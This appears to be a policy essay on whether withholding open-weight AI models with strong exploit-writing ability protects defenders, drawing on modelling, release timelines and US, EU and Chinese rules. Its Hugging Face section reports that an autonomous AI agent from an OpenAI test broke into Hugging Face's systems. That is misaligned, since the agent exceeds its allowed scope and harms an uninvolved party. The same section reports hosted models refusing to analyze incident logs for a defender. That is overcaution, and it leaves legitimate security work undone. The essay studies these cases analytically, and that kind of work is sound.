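With a 143-day delay, defenders who take five months to fix software instead of two years improve their chance by 39 percentage points. Extending the delay to a year adds only 16 points for the fast defenders and 11 for the slow ones. At least on these assumptions, money spent on fixing software faster may do more than a longer delay. Glasswing's corporate partners look more like the middle column and its open-source projects more like the last, though the patch counts don't measure *μ* directly.

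### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a capability may also delay ordinary defenders outside any special programme, who have to look for substitutes too. Commey sets the rate at which they find one at 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years, compared with 1.05 years for serious attackers such as states and well-funded criminal groups.

After a year of restriction, 61% of such attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of such defenders. Publishing the weights at the start would have given access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, restriction hurts defenders more than attackers whenever defenders are slower to find substitutes.

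This doesn't show that publishing is better, because the comparison leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route to a strong model and so get nearly the full benefit of publication. It also leaves out that nobody can recall the weights. And the model may not be equally useful to both sides.

Commey's own baseline illustrates the last point. It sets the model's direct usefulness at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. Over a full year, publication adds more for defenders (0.47 against 0.43). Over 143 days it adds slightly more for attackers (0.76 against 0.72), because few on either side would have found a substitute yet. The two are equal at about seven months. So over intervals as short as the recent lags, these figures don't support the claim that restriction mostly hurts defenders. In Commey's full model, open release also gets many more defenders involved,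 which could shift the advantage back to them.

The full model compares four policies. In the baseline case, a defender-first period followed by publication with safeguards ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Permanent control ranks third and publication with minimal restrictions last. The best defender-first period lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading that as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

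All these rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured how long real attackers or defenders take. Commey varied 13 inputs over 2,048 combinations. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a defender-first period in 31%, and permanent control in 18%. Widening the input ranges raised permanent control's share to 32%, and narrowing them cut it to 8%. These shares depend on the assumptions chosen, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right.

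The one observed interval suggests that withholding a capability affects both attackers and outside defenders less than the baseline implies. GLM-5.3 gave everyone a near substitute for Mythos Preview's exploit writing after 0.39 years, much sooner than the 1.43 years that Commey's defenders wait on average. If lags stay that short, withholding can't delay either group for long.

Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model then deprives defenders of a tool without taking anything from the state. The only reasons left to withhold it are to keep it from criminals who have no equivalent and to reduce the risk of irreversible losses.

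### What publishing adds

Kapoor and colleagues judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of tools people already have. By that standard, withholding a model does not reduce risk once an equally capable one is public. Moonshot used similar reasoning for Kimi K3.1 Pro, aiming not to advance what freely available models could do.

GLM-5.3 shows why the test has to look at one skill at a time. It improved only modestly on earlier open-weight models at finding flaws but greatly at writing exploits, so most of its marginal risk came from exploit writing. Closed models could already write better exploits, but their developers had safeguards in place and could monitor who used them.

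The best reply to the marginal-risk argument is Bengio and colleagues' point that small steps add up. Kimi K3 scored about 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. If a reviewer accepted every step of that size, open-weight models would go from 24% to 64% in five releases. A reviewer can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed level, such as what was public a year earlier. The comparison can be useful even if developers don't agree on the level.

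Another argument for openness is that open-weight models have benefits closed models can't easily match, many of which Tse and colleagues list. Hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, and people can use one without an internet connection. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and some research on how models work requires the weights. Communities can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also make it harder for a few firms to control the technology.

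Privacy is a benefit, but Saxe warns that it helps criminals too. Outside checking is easier than privacy to provide without publishing the weights, because a developer can give auditors and university researchers supervised access to them. However, the developer then chooses its own examiners.

Tse and colleagues, who favour openness where the risk is acceptable, also point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw published ones. This is a reason to wait when the risk is uncertain. Waiting means forgoing the benefits of release in the meantime, but if the lag is a few months, another developer may soon supply many of them anyway.

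The hardest argument to answer is that holding a capability back leaves small defenders without it. About 200 organisations were in Glasswing by June, but the people who maintain most of the world's software are not in any such programme. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), an unnamed security researcher says that restricting the best American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what is coming. But volunteer maintainers already have more reported flaws than they can fix. A free model that finds more flaws would help them only if it also helped them check reports and write patches.

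### Hugging Face and the refused logs

The most cited example of an open-weight model helping a defender comes from Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. The intrusion came from OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later investigated and attributed the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model, according to Commey.

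Hugging Face needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done. It first sent the logs to leading models through commercial services, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

Safeguards on closed models can block a defender in an emergency, and a model the defender controls can get around the problem. Commey warns against concluding more than that from this case. Nobody compared the models side by side, Hugging Face did not name the services that refused, and nobody knows how often such refusals happen. Hugging Face itself recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have their own vetted model ready for the work those models refuse.

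That model doesn't have to be public. A developer could supply a private copy to organisations that respond to attacks, or offer identified responders an emergency mode that logs everything they do. Either would have solved Hugging Face's problem, assuming it qualified. But GLM-5.2 was available that day and no such arrangement was, which is a fair point in favour of open weights as things stand.

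Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated, according to The Next Web. He says attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Glasswing's patch counts support Papadatos's view for open-source software and, to some extent, Delangue's for companies like Mozilla. Attackers can also use GLM-5.2 without anyone's approval.

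### June 2026: a withdrawal and a release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared on 13 June, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, and its weights were released on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026). On 23 June, Axios reported that officials were still debating how to release Anthropic's models, which returned on 1 July.

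Many people took this as proof that restriction was futile. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans "cutting each other off left and right". Sivesind pointed out that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Mythos at finding software flaws, an outcome that American export controls were meant to prevent. Uren concluded that governments should worry less about export bans and guardrails on frontier models, and prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

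The episode shows that a government can take a closed model away from everyone at once, which it can't do once a model's weights are published. It also left defenders less time with the model. If people outside Glasswing lost Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July, they had it for about 61 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, instead of 80.

GLM-5.2 does not appear to have replaced what the government had withdrawn. CAISI rated its hacking ability as equal to that of a closed model from February, and by Z.ai's own figures it scored 24.4% at exploit writing, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. The first open-weight model with exploit-writing ability near that of Mythos Preview came 77 days after the order, so attackers without another way to get that capability had no equivalent when GLM-5.2 came out. As far as anyone knows, the timing was also a coincidence. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before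 12 June, and would presumably have released it whatever Washington did.

The episode is also weak evidence about holding back a model from the start, because the public already had access to Fable 5 and descriptions of both models' abilities when the order came. The three-week withdrawal, which included no programme for defenders, is a poor test of whether a planned delay can help, and Glasswing is a better one.

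### How the rules treat open weights

US testing policy focuses on closed models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, Lawfare reports. The White House had finished the framework by 4 August, when officials met AI companies to discuss testing for hacking risk (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). It reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web. If reviews delayed closed models by 30 days and open-weight models kept their own schedule, the public would have a month less with closed models before comparable open-weight ones appeared.

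The US government treated Chinese open-weight models separately from Trump's AI framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a description of the framework as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" and reports that restrictions on Chinese models were still being negotiated elsewhere. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model by distillation, while defending open-weight development in general.

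The administration considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. Just Security reports that it also considered declaring a national emergency, which would have let the president restrict commercial transactions involving the models. In response, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. The administration backed off for the time being. The White House preferred to ban specific models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

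Companies on both sides of the argument have commercial interests. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accusing the leading closed companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The Decoder notes that most of the letter's backers do business with open models, and that Microsoft and Google sell access to such models. Commey argues that a company earns money from restricted access whether or not the restriction improves security, and that a company may publish weights to weaken a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

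A ban on American hosting could delay some misuse, since few people can run the largest models themselves. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. But the ban would mostly affect law-abiding companies, and criminals could rent from hosts abroad or use copies they already had. Commey observes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing one it has already trained.

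The EU's AI Act does not generally ban open weights, and it relaxes some duties for developers who release them. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence, with information about its design and use, need not prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The documentation exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The largest open-weight models of 2026 probably exceed that threshold, though their developers seldom publish how much computation they used.

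Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission demand a recall, which could end access to a closed model within a day. If a model's weights had already been published, a recall could remove them from official download pages and European hosting services, but private copies would remain.

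China promotes open weights and regulates the services built on them. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require companies that serve the public to meet duties on content, data protection, labelling and incident handling. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The rules don't cover research, internal use or copies of the weights abroad. Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch that the rules are meant to address political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. In international forums, the government has called for open-source communities across borders, with safety rules that vary by level of risk.

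Chinese companies have therefore mostly decided for themselves whether to hold back dangerous capabilities. A national standards body has recommended that developers of open models disclose risks and clearly define prohibited uses. The framework Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai goes further, but it is voluntary, as was Z.ai's two-week hold.
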